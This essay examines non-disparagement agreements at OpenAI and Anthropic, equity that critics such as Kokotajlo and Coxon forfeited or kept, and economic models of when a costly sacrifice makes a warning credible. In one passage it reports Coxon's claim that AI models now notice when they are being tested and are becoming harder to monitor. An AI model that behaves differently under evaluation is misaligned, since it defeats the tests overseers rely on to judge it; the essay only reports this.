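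McCandlish also said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka called this a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden it. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, confirmed that his own had been explicit, though he thought McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then wrote that the company was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". This effectively conceded Habryka's main point, but it was not the plain admission he had asked for. Nanda had also asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the clauses on subjects other than safety. The company released him from his entire agreement, but that did not settle that question for anyone else.

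Anthropic's terms differed greatly from OpenAI's, because someone who turned them down would have lost her severance pay but kept her vested equity. Companies also pay severance mostly to people they dismiss or lay off. Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses are both common in severance letters, where the confidentiality is usually meant to keep other staff from learning how much someone was paid. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #72*, found such agreements "reasonably normal" provided that people could disclose them and that safety was exempt. He worried that Anthropic might answer an unwelcome criticism by saying that it wasn't about safety.

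How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on the share of leavers who are bound, which was probably much lower at Anthropic. If it was 20%, one leaver's silence would lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of a problem from 30% to 19%, compared with 28% if 80% were bound. The 20% is a guess, because Anthropic did not say how many people had signed or whether anyone who resigned had received the terms. The people most likely to have signed were those the company dismissed, and they may have had the most to complain about, although some of their complaints would have been unfair.

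Letting signers reveal their agreements was arguably the most useful change. A former employee can now say that she signed a non-disparagement agreement without criticising anyone, and outsiders then know not to take her silence as approval. Anthropic's delay in telling the public is harder to excuse. By its own account, it began changing its forms on 1 June, just after the OpenAI affair, but it told the public only after Habryka forced it to address the issue. Until then, outsiders had good reason to think that the problem was confined to OpenAI.

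### What former staff said after OpenAI released them

OpenAI's release of its former staff from non-disparagement clauses in late May 2024 resembles a natural experiment. Within days, a large group who had promised not to criticise the company became free to do so, except for people whose clauses were mutual. If the clauses had been holding back a lot of criticism, some of it should then have come out.

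Two former employees spoke up that week. The agreements had silenced only one of them, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out* presented both as silenced. The other, Krueger, called for better decision-making, documentation and enforcement of OpenAI's own policies, among other things. She is one of the four people whom the LessWrong list identified as never bound, so the release can't explain why she spoke. Her own departure and those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, whose concerns she shared, are likelier causes.

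Hilton had been bound by a non-disparagement agreement, but he had left OpenAI on good terms and had not planned to criticise it. When he did speak, he spoke about the agreement itself. An outsider who took his earlier silence to mean he had no serious complaint about the company would have been roughly right, but only by luck, because the agreement barred him from voicing one anyway.

In early June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that anyone hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed, and suggested the signatories' remaining agreements as one possible explanation. OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to protect internal information. An outsider would expect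 vague criticism both from people who had nothing serious to report and from people whose best evidence was confidential.

Barnes's account supports the second explanation. She recalled that fear of financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. Having signed probably had some effect, mainly because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with secrets. She thought the non-disparagement clause restrained safety criticism less than confidentiality did, and less than the companies' informal power, for instance to stop collaborating with a critic or to make life harder for her friends on the staff. She also thought it mattered less than many researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. OpenAI's release removed none of these pressures. This is one person's recollection, and METR depends on good relations with AI companies,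 but Barnes had no obvious reason to play down a clause she openly opposed.

New criticism is hard to interpret too. A former employee who spoke out in June 2024 may have been waiting years to do so, may have been angry about the clause, or may have had a journalist call her for the first time. Comparing people whom OpenAI had released from their agreements with people who had never signed would help separate these explanations. If both groups became more critical in the same weeks, the news was probably responsible. Krueger's statement suggests that it was, but she is a single case, and no systematic count of the two groups appears to exist.

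Continued silence would be strong evidence against a serious problem only if most released employees would speak up about one. The 60% chance of speaking up in the worked example might be right for a safety researcher who saw the important decisions. For an ordinary engineer with a new job, the chance may be closer to 3% if there is a serious problem, compared with 1% if there isn't. Her silence would then lower the outsider's estimated probability of a serious problem only from 30% to 29.6%, even though she is completely free to speak. Among 400 such people, the outsider should expect about 12 critics if there is a serious problem and four if there isn't, so the total number of critics would be far more informative than any one person's silence.

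The former employees for whom 60% is realistic are mostly senior, and some of them were still bound. Piper wrote that Sutskever's clause was mutual, and that Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI probably had mutual clauses too. Sutskever had led OpenAI's research and helped to dismiss its chief executive, but if his clause was mutual, the release did not cover him, and an outsider should infer very little from his not criticising the company.

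## What critics gave up and what they kept

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers and expected to lose about $2 million in equity as a result, but he kept it. He still became known as the researcher who gave up that money so that he could criticise the company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, lost equity because he left early, not because he refused to sign anything.

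People say both men gave up their equity, which can mean four different things. A critic may refuse to sign an agreement while the company threatens her vested equity, lose vested equity, resign before any of her equity vests, or give away equity she could have kept. Critics can also take risks that don't involve equity, as Sofia Liguori did when she left Google DeepMind fearing a lawsuit.

A critic can lose much more or less than she expected. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that refusing to sign will cost her $1 million, she accepts an expected loss of $900,000, even if the company later backs down and she loses nothing. The expected loss is a better guide than the actual loss to how much she wanted to speak, because it is what she had in mind when she decided.

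| Person | Decision | Loss expected at the time | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Refused to sign while OpenAI threatened his vested equity | About $1.7 million | None |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Refused to sign in return for equity that had not vested | Close to $1 million | Probably the same |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Resigned two months before his equity would have vested | All his Anthropic equity, value undisclosed | The same |
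| Beth Barnes, formerly OpenAI, 2023 | Sold her vested equity to avoid a conflict of interest | Little, if the price was fair | The later growth in its value |
| Andrew Ho, OpenAI, 2026 | Called AI companies overvalued while holding equity he could not sell | Probably little | None known |

Nobody in the table had vested equity taken away. This fits Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used its power to take back vested equity, which Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*.

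### Daniel Kokotajlo's 85%

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked there for about two years, mostly forecasting AI progress and considering how the company should prepare for AI as capable as people. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. In a public statement that June, he wrote that the exit papers and his exchanges with the company had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign the papers. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical.

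The best-known estimate of what Kokotajlo stood to lose comes from a LessWrong discussion in May 2024. A user called simeon_c suggested that AI safety donors should reward him. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was considering raising money for this and asked how much Kokotajlo had passed up. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was hard to value but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked him to clarify the percentage, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 of equity he had given up.

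In June he told The New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it. In September TIME put the figure at about $2 million. At 85% of the total, the lower figure implies that the family had about $300,000 in other assets, and the higher one about $350,000. The two valuations may differ because of rounding or the price per unit used. Both are rough, because he could not have sold the equity on the day he refused.

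Refusing spared him further obligations when he left, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He said in the LessWrong discussion that he was "still not completely free to speak". He could call OpenAI reckless but not freely publish internal documents to support the charge.

He also wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. So he was risking most of his family's wealth for a freedom he might never have used, unlike someone who already has a damaging story and has to decide what publishing it is worth to her.

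### Why he refused when others signed

A year later, Kokotajlo described the decision in more detail to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Some of his friends had signed the papers on their last day without reading them through. He recalled that the warning about equity came near the top and the promise not to criticise OpenAI a couple of pages later. Those who noticed the clause could easily have assumed it was standard, and he wasn't sure himself whether it was.

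Kokotajlo was nearly persuaded that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would hardly dare to sue him. He called this argument very strong and imagined that many of his colleagues had accepted it. Signing and then speaking out would also have been far cheaper than refusing, as it was for the employee with $2 million in the earlier example. He may have rejected the idea partly because he objected to the policy itself. His temperament may also have mattered. He told Patel that he had been very afraid throughout, especially of breaking the law, so a plan that relied on breaking a contract would not have appealed to him.

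His beliefs about AI made the money matter less to him. In 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He told Patel he had asked himself whether he would rather have the extra money or something else once the transformation was over. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that money will be useless by the time they can spend it, $1.7 million is worth about $850,000 to them, which is still a lot to give up.

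He also told Patel that his family wasn't poor and that the equity "basically didn't make a difference" to its well-being. That seems slightly at odds with the 85% figure, though both can be true, since a couple with $300,000 and good job prospects can live comfortably. But he told Patel this after he knew that he had kept the equity. In 2024 there was a real risk of losing it, and he has thanked his wife for sharing that risk.

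### Whether he kept the equity

In late 2024, Kokotajlo said in the podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, from The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI had changed its policies under public pressure, "so I got to keep my equity after all". The host said in his introduction that the equity had been "restored", which might suggest that OpenAI had cancelled it and then given it back.

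OpenAI probably never took Kokotajlo's vested equity, although he wrote in May as if it was already gone. He gave 12 April as the day he left, and OpenAI's contract allowed leavers 60 days to sign its exit agreement, so he had until 11 June. On 23 May, 19 days before that deadline, OpenAI sent a letter promising not to cancel vested units. He would have lost his equity only if the company had acted before its own deadline.

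The letter mattered to Kokotajlo because Altman's apology five days earlier had offered individual help only to people who had signed an old agreement. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that this excluded him, though Altman had also promised that vested equity was safe in general.

Whether Kokotajlo has since sold any of the equity does not appear to be public. OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold by May 2026, so if he still held all of the equity then, it may have been worth more than $10 million, depending on how much new investment had diluted it. He could not have known in April 2024 that he was risking that much, or that he would get to keep it.

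He gained from the refusal in other ways too. He had expected a small news story and some praise from people who worry about AI safety, but the refusal led to an uproar that changed OpenAI's policy and earned him a reputation that helped his later work. The writer Scott Alexander told Patel that he had joined Kokotajlo's forecasting project partly because Kokotajlo "had attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars". The word "attempted" is accurate, though most descriptions of the case leave it out.

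### Paying critics back

The proposal by simeon_c to compensate Kokotajlo would have lowered the cost of refusing to sign. For example, an employee who was sure her company would cancel her $1.7 million in equity, but expected donors to replace a third of it, would expect to lose about $1.13 million. If more employees expected such payments, more of them could afford to refuse. Kokotajlo had decided before the proposal appeared, and he told the other users not to worry about his family.

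One commenter preferred funding a lawsuit against OpenAI to having donors compensate former employees. Compensation would leave OpenAI with the equity it had taken, while a court victory could protect everyone who left later. Habryka thought legal action was a slightly better use of the money but that both were probably worth funding. OpenAI's reversal made the question less urgent before anyone had to choose.

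Another commenter asked whether Kokotajlo should have signed and given the money to good causes, assuming he would have used it that way. The reply was that someone who has promised not to criticise a major AI company should probably not lead an AI safety organisation or work on AI policy, and that Kokotajlo might well do either. On this view, signing would have limited his career options. This limit matters mainly to people who want such jobs, and would not have affected an engineer planning to join another software company.

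### Leopold Aschenbrenner's unvested equity

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. OpenAI told staff he had leaked information. He says that he shared a planning document with three outside researchers, which was normal at the time, and that OpenAI also cited a memo on weak security that he sent to board members.

In an interview with Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had fired him just before his *cliff*, the date when the first part of an employee's equity vests. The company still offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed its exit agreement. He refused, saying that "freedom is priceless".

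Aschenbrenner's position differed from Kokotajlo's because he had no vested equity that OpenAI could threaten to take away. OpenAI was offering him something he would not otherwise have received in return for his promise, as severance deals normally do. That would have made the agreement easier to defend in court. Aschenbrenner himself called it "pretty rough" to make vested equity depend on a signature, but said a severance agreement might be different.

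Aschenbrenner probably lost more by refusing than Kokotajlo did. OpenAI's promise of 23 May covered vested units, and his had not vested. Kokotajlo told Patel in 2025 that, as far as he knew, Aschenbrenner had "just actually lost it", though neither he nor Patel was certain. If that is right, Aschenbrenner lost the most by refusing OpenAI's terms, even though the terms applied to him were the most conventional.

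He ended up almost $1 million worse off than if he had signed. He lost nothing compared with an ordinary dismissal with no offer, but the comparison with signing is the right one for judging his decision, because the money was available and he turned it down. Still, people generally find it easier to refuse money they have never had than to hand over money they already think of as theirs, so his refusal may have been less painful than you would expect from the amount.

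Few other refusals are on record. The man whom OpenAI threatened to exclude from equity sales had declined its first agreement, but it is not public whether he later signed. Anyone who refused had no duty to keep the papers secret and could have told a journalist once the story broke. Refusals seem to have been rare because so few people have done this, although some may have refused and kept quiet to avoid attention.

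A former employee may be free of a non-disparagement agreement without having refused to sign one. One former OpenAI employee who replied to the LessWrong appeal had left before his first vesting date, so he had no vested equity for OpenAI to use against him. He did not describe leaving then as a sacrifice.

### Jacob Coxon's missing two months

Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 and resigned after four months. In the post announcing his resignation, he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop*, published by Axios. He told her that Anthropic staff have to stay for six months before their equity vests, so he left two months too early to receive any. He still held equity in OpenAI. The interview doesn't give the value of the equity he gave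 up or the equity he kept.

A hypothetical grant shows how much an employee can lose by leaving at that point. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in equity that vests evenly over four years, with nothing paid out until she has worked for six months. She earns about $83,000 of equity a month on paper. If she leaves after four months, she forfeits about $333,000, whereas staying two more months would get her $500,000. Coxon's figure could be much higher or lower, depending on his grant and on how investors value Anthropic.

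He could probably have had both the equity and the freedom to criticise. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. If that was still true, he could have stayed until November, resigned with his first instalment and published the same warning. In that case, he gave up the equity by leaving in September, not by speaking out. Kokotajlo, by contrast, would have faced the same threat to his equity even if he had waited two months to leave.

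There are respectable reasons for not waiting. Coxon told Mills that he reached his breaking point because AI models were becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win, and someone who believes that may not want to help for another two months. Leaving early also let him say that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answered people who suspect that AI companies' staff exaggerate the power of their technology to attract investors. Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned from Google over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

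Coxon's remaining equity is in OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, so a criticism that hurt only Anthropic might benefit him slightly. In the same interview, he said that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", which helped to justify pushing ahead. A reader could suspect that his equity influenced that remark. But his main message is that the whole industry is moving too fast, and if he persuaded governments to slow it down, his OpenAI equity would probably lose value.

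In November he argued for slower AI development in a conversation at Stanford with Rob Reich, a political theorist there, which Grayson (2026) covered in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. It is unclear whether he would be more credible if he gave up his OpenAI equity as well. That sacrifice would differ from the one he made in September, because he already owns this equity and would lose nothing by keeping it. Giving it away or selling it would remove both his small interest in harming Anthropic and his larger interest in OpenAI's growth, though selling it would leave him with the money.

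### Selling equity and giving it away

Beth Barnes's job at METR includes evaluating models made by OpenAI, her former employer. In the 2024 LessWrong discussion, she wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to minimise any real or perceived conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have sold it sooner, but OpenAI seldom gave her the chance. In September 2021, when she could neither sell nor donate the equity, she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of whatever it turned out to be worth.

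Someone who sells equity at a fair price loses nothing on the day, because she swaps an uncertain asset for cash of the same value. Many financial advisers would recommend that to anyone with most of her wealth in one company. Barnes did miss a large rise in value afterward. If she sold in the earlier of the two rounds that began in 2023, equity that fetched $100,000 might have been worth nearly $3 million by May 2026, before dilution. Because of her pledge, though, four-fifths of that gain would have gone to charity.

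Jacob Hilton noted in the same discussion that several jobs in AI policy and safety evaluation require people to give up or donate their equity in AI companies. Another commenter favoured applying such a rule consistently but warned that it would create odd incentives. For example, a researcher with $5 million in equity that she can't sell may decide not to take a government job, leaving it to someone who has spent less time inside the companies. She would lose much less under a rule that let her sell at the next opportunity and kept her out of decisions about the company until then.

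OpenAI later gave in to years of frustration over its ban on donating equity and allowed current and former employees to give theirs to charity, Field reports in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. People who had received grants worth hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2019 could now donate millions. A critic who donates equity is certain to lose it, whereas Kokotajlo risked losing his. In the United States, she may recover part of its value through a tax deduction, and she may have planned to give the money away anyway. A $1 million donation can therefore cost one person far more than another.

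### Critics who still hold equity

Many critics keep their equity. Hilton disclosed in the LessWrong discussion that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Days later he signed the open letter that called on AI companies to let their staff raise concerns about risk and not to punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". Hilton stood to benefit from that last request, but so did every other former employee with equity, whether or not they agreed with him about safety. While he held the equity, anything he said that damaged OpenAI could also have damaged his own finances.

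Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, has described that position more bluntly. On X, he advised his former colleagues to sell their equity whenever the company let them. He thought the leading AI companies were overvalued, and that OpenAI's price could plausibly halve after it listed on the stock market but was unlikely to double. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho himself held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the waiting period after the listing ended. He called them a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

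If his warning had knocked 5% off OpenAI's price, it would have cost him $35,000. He had little reason to expect that from one post, even one that drew hundreds of thousands of views, so his expected loss was probably small. He was also starting a company to sell training data to AI laboratories, and his argument that they still lacked the data to teach their models good judgement was also an argument for buying his product. His complaint was about money and had little to do with safety, but he could not have profited from a fall in the price of shares he was unable to sell. A critic who sells her shares before calling the company overvalued has less to lose if people believe her.

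Ho had those shares only because OpenAI had changed its rules. The company used to make new staff wait 12 months before any equity vested, which was the industry standard. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). With the same $4 million grant, vesting evenly over four years, someone who left after six months would have $500,000 in vested equity under the new rules and none under the 12-month wait.

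| Employee leaves after | Keeps with a 12-month wait | Keeps with a six-month wait | Keeps with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $333,000 |
| 8 months | $0 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| 11 months | $0 | $917,000 | $917,000 |

If Coxon had resigned from a company with no waiting period, he would have left with four months' worth of equity, and leaving would have cost him much less. Aschenbrenner, dismissed just short of a year, would already have owned most of what OpenAI offered him for his signature. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also makes it cheaper to resign early on principle, but someone who does so is more likely to leave with a financial stake in the company she wants to criticise.

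## Whether paying a price makes a claim more credible

Scott Alexander joined Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting project partly because Kokotajlo had been willing to lose millions of dollars, and many readers of Jacob Coxon's resignation post probably trusted him for a similar reason. The argument behind that trust has four steps:

1. Someone who didn't believe a warning would not give up a lot of money to make it.
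2. This critic gave up a lot of money.
3. So she believes the warning.
4. So the warning is more likely to be true.

Economists call her sacrifice a *costly signal*, an act that informs others because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Most of the argument concerns her sincerity (whether she believes what she says), and only the last step concerns her accuracy (whether what she says is true).

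### How a cost can carry information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a university degree could help employers even if students learned nothing useful. Suppose employers can't tell able applicants from weak ones, and graduates earn $100,000 more over the first years of a career. The effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing $60,000 for an able student and $140,000 for a weak one. Able students enrol and weak ones don't, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability. The signal works because getting a degree takes less effort for able students than for weak ones.

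Forfeiting equity doesn't obviously cost a liar more than an honest critic. If refusing to sign an exit agreement costs $2 million, both lose the same amount. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds this kind of signal, which economists call *burning money*, to a standard model of an adviser whose interests differ from those of the person she advises. *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) points out that the cost of burning money does not vary with what the adviser knows. Burning money can still be informative, because advisers who know different things gain different amounts from being believed.

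Suppose an adviser knows how dangerous an AI model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the adviser always wants them 10 points stricter. If she can only talk, she will exaggerate, and the regulator will discount what she says. Say the true danger is 60, and a gap between the rules and what she wants costs her $100 times the square of the gap. If the regulator took her at her word, an honest report would leave a gap of 10, which would cost her $10,000. Claiming 61 would cut the gap to 9 and the cost to $8,100, saving her $1,900.

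Now suppose the regulator believes her only if she burns $2,000 for every point of danger she claims. Exaggerating by one point would cost her $2,000 and gain her $1,900, while understating by one would save her $2,000 but cost her $2,100 by widening the gap to 11. Her best choice is to claim 60 and burn $120,000, and the regulator can work out the danger from the amount she burned. Kartik found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem but confirmed that it is possible for the regulator to learn everything the adviser knows from the money she burns.

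A departing employee does not choose how much money to give up, because the exit terms and the vesting schedule set the amount. Kokotajlo would have risked the same $1.7 million whether he went on to call OpenAI slightly careless or a danger to humanity, so people could not judge from the sum how serious a danger he had seen. Small sacrifices are even less informative. Kartik proved that when nobody can give up more than a little money, the result stays close to what talk alone would achieve.

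A bigger difficulty in applying these models to AI critics is that the models assume the person sending the signal already knows the truth. Spence's students know how able they are, and the adviser knows that the danger is 60. An engineer who resigns over an AI model may have misjudged it. If she has, giving up more money would not reveal her mistake, because she doesn't know she has made one.

### What an insincere critic could gain

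An insincere critic would give up $1 million if she expected to gain something she valued more, such as fame, a better job or revenge on a manager.

Suppose resigning early would cost a researcher $333,000, and becoming famous would be worth $5 million to her because it would attract investors to her new company. If she thinks her resignation post has a 2% chance of making her famous, that chance is worth $100,000, so she still expects to lose money by resigning. To expect to break even, she would have to think the chance was about 7%. A gain she didn't foresee doesn't count, because it doesn't reduce the loss she was willing to risk when she resigned.

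Coxon became famous within a day or so. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks Coxon had no idea what was coming. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, he argues that the resignation looked like a "fairly innocuous event", one more researcher quitting over safety, and that the news spread because the public had recently become much more worried about AI. Lambert was guessing at what Coxon expected, but no earlier resignation had reached an audience of that size, which supports his guess.

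Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AI as capable as people, takes a more hostile view. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI catastrophe who chose his moment with help from an organised network experienced with the press. If that is right, Coxon could have expected a larger audience than Lambert supposes, and the admiration of people he knew. Even so, Goertzel writes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Respect from people who fear AI matters most to someone who shares their fear, so the prospect of gaining it is a weak reason to suspect that Coxon was pretending.

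Goertzel's account is a stronger reason to doubt how much outsiders can learn from the resignation. He says that Coxon belonged to this network before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who already expected a catastrophe when he took the job may have learned little there to change his mind, in which case his leaving reveals less about what goes on inside the company. He could also have found strong new evidence for what he already believed, and outsiders can't tell which happened from the equity he lost.

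### If money will soon be worthless

People who expect AI to destroy or transform the world have less use for money, so critics sometimes object that they sacrifice little by giving it up. The objection is partly right, because having less use for money makes the sacrifice less admirable. But it also makes the sacrifice better evidence of what they believe.

Two colleagues might each hold $2 million in equity. One sincerely thinks there is a 50% chance that money will be useless before she can spend hers, so the equity is worth $1 million to her. The other says the same in public but privately expects an ordinary retirement, so his is worth the full $2 million to him. If speaking out is worth $1.2 million to each of them, only the sincere one will give up her equity to do it. This again meets Spence's condition that a signal must cost less for people who have the quality it indicates.

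A researcher who expects AI to make money useless soon has less reason to value her equity, so forfeiting it is easier for her than for someone who only pretends to expect this. That difference makes forfeiture better evidence of sincerity, but only for claims about catastrophe or transformation. If she accuses her company of hiding an embarrassing test result, she could believe that money will soon be useless and still be lying about the test.

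### From 48% to 58%

Suppose 1,000 people make serious accusations against AI companies, and 700 of them are sincere. Suppose also that 60% of the sincere accusations are true, because honest people sometimes misread the evidence, and that 20% of the insincere ones are true, because people who say whatever suits them are occasionally right. Then 420 sincere accusations and 60 insincere ones are true, so a listener who knows nothing else should give any one accusation a 48% chance of being true.

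Now suppose 10% of the sincere accusers make a large financial sacrifice, and only 1% of the insincere ones do. That gives 70 sincere people and three insincere ones, so the chance that a given person in this group is sincere is 96%, up from 70%. But only about 43 of the 73 accusations are true, so the chance that a given accusation is true has risen from 48% to about 58%.

If *s* is the chance that the speaker is sincere, the chance that her accusation is true is:

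0.2 + 0.4 × *s*

A listener who was certain she was sincere would still be only 60% confident that her claim was true. If sincere people were a hundred times more likely than insincere people to make her sacrifice, seeing her make it would bring the listener to 59.8%, so making the sacrifice larger soon adds little.

A sacrifice raises an accusation's credibility more when the listener starts out suspicious. Someone who thinks that only 20% of accusers are sincere would give an accusation a 28% chance of being true if the accuser had sacrificed nothing, and a 49% chance if the accuser had made the same sacrifice.

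Sincere people can be badly wrong about the kind of question AI critics address. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transport worker, spent about $140,000, much of it his savings, on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. His sincerity was hard to doubt. An AI researcher has far better evidence for her forecasts than Fitzpatrick had for his, but listeners have to examine the evidence to learn that, because both might have given up the same amount of money.

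### Eyewitnesses and forecasters

The 60% in the example is how often sincere people are right, which depends heavily on the kind of claim. A sincere engineer is more likely to be right when she says her team skipped a test, because she was probably there, than when she predicts something unprecedented, such as AI killing everyone by 2030.

| Type of claim | How often sincere people are right | Chance it is true before the sacrifice | Chance after it |
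|---|---|---|---|
| An event the speaker saw | 90% | 69% | 87% |
| A judgement about the company's safety work | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| A long-range forecast | 30% | 27% | 30% |

In all three rows, the sacrifice is the same and 70% of speakers are sincere. The sacrifice adds 18 percentage points for the eyewitness but only three for the forecaster, because an eyewitness would be wrong mainly by lying, while a forecaster can easily be honest and wrong. The percentages are invented, and some forecasters do much better than 30%, but the gap would remain as long as eyewitnesses are more reliable than forecasters.

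Coxon made both kinds of claim in his interview with Mills. He said that AI models now notice when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also said that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. His lost equity is good evidence that he was honest about the models he worked with. It gives much less support to his prediction, on which equally honest and experienced people disagree.

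A listener also has to ask which belief would explain the sacrifice. When Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms, he did not yet know what he would want to say about the company. His refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and wanted to be free to criticise it. It is much weaker evidence for any particular forecast he published later, since he could have refused without holding that view.

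### When paying goes with being right

The limit of 60% assumes that sincere people who make a sacrifice are as accurate as sincere people who don't. But someone with excellent evidence may be more confident, and so more willing to make the sacrifice. Suppose that in the group of 1,000, 15% of the sincere accusers who are right make the sacrifice, and only 5% of those who are wrong. Then 63 sincere accusers who are right, 14 who are wrong and the three insincere ones make it, and about 80% of their accusations are true. If the two rates are swapped, so that mistaken accusers are more willing to make the sacrifice, 33% are true.

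People who have checked their evidence carefully have good reason to be confident, but people who have never considered that they might be wrong also believe they have good reason.

A sacrifice is even harder to interpret when the stakes are large. Someone who values giving a correct warning at $1 million, and would lose $500,000 by giving it, should do so only if she is at least 50% sure she is right. If she instead values it at $50 million because she thinks it might help prevent human extinction, she should give it even if she is only 1% sure. A person who gives up a lot of money to warn of a huge danger may therefore think she is probably wrong. Kokotajlo was not in that position, since he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, but listeners couldn't have inferred that from his financial sacrifice alone.

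Making a sacrifice can also change what a person believes. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some students go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. These students rated a dull discussion more highly than students who had joined easily did, apparently because they did not want to think they had suffered for nothing. A critic who gave up most of her wealth may find it similarly hard to admit that the company has improved. Her sacrifice is good evidence of what she believed when she made it, but a listener should be a little more careful with what she says five years later.

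### Statements against interest

American courts apply a related idea when deciding whether a witness may repeat what somebody else said outside court. They generally don't allow this as proof that the statement was true, because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. The federal rules of evidence make an exception for a *statement against interest* when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests when she made it that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. If a man tells a neighbour that he owes a colleague $5,000 and then dies, a court may let the neighbour repeat the remark.

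Under the exception, courts judge the speaker's sincerity by their interests when they made the statement, regardless of what happened afterwards. To check accuracy, courts generally rely on a separate requirement that the speaker had first-hand knowledge of the facts.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). The driver of a car containing 19 kilograms of cocaine had told investigators that he was delivering it for another man. The court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, not the parts that blame someone else. The same caution is useful with AI critics. Suppose a former safety tester writes that she approved a model without finishing her tests, and that her manager told her to. The admission could end her career, so she probably believes it. But it doesn't make her accusation more credible,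 because blaming her manager makes her look better.

### The critic who keeps her equity

A critic with equity in the company loses money if her criticism succeeds. If she has given up her equity, she has none to protect, but her criticism also costs her less. It is questionable to call her more credible than usual in both cases, in the first because she has a stake and in the second because she has none.

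Holding equity and giving it up can each make a former employee more credible, but on different claims. Someone who holds equity has a financial reason to praise the company and to avoid criticising it, so her criticism deserves extra weight and her praise deserves less. Someone without equity has no financial reason to do either, so giving up equity adds most to the credibility of a former employee's praise. When Beth Barnes's organisation, METR, evaluates an OpenAI model, her sale of her OpenAI equity matters most if the verdict is favourable.

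In his interview, for example, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He had reason to leave this out, because it weakened his own case and his remaining equity was in a rival. He also had no Anthropic equity to protect. The statement is therefore one of the more believable things he said about the company.

How much extra weight a shareholder's criticism deserves depends on how much money she expects to lose by making it, not on how much her shares are worth. If Andrew Ho thought his post had one chance in a thousand of knocking 5% off OpenAI's price, his expected loss on the $700,000 in shares that Roytburg reported was $35. A loss that small might not stop a reasonable person from saying something she doubted.

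An equity holder who criticizes the company can lose much more from the company's reaction than from a fall in the share price. Under OpenAI's old terms, an employee with $2 million in units might have thought that publishing a criticism carried a 10% chance of permanent exclusion from equity sales. If exclusion cost her three-quarters of the units' value, her expected loss from publishing would have been $150,000. She would have faced that risk again with every new criticism. Someone who gives up all her equity takes the loss once and can then say what she likes, including things she hasn't thought about carefully.

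Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the non-disparagement agreement is the strongest evidence of his sincerity, because it put his equity at risk. After OpenAI promised not to cancel that equity, his criticism of the company went against his financial interest only slightly, in that it might have lowered the equity's value.

### Why audiences believe people who pay

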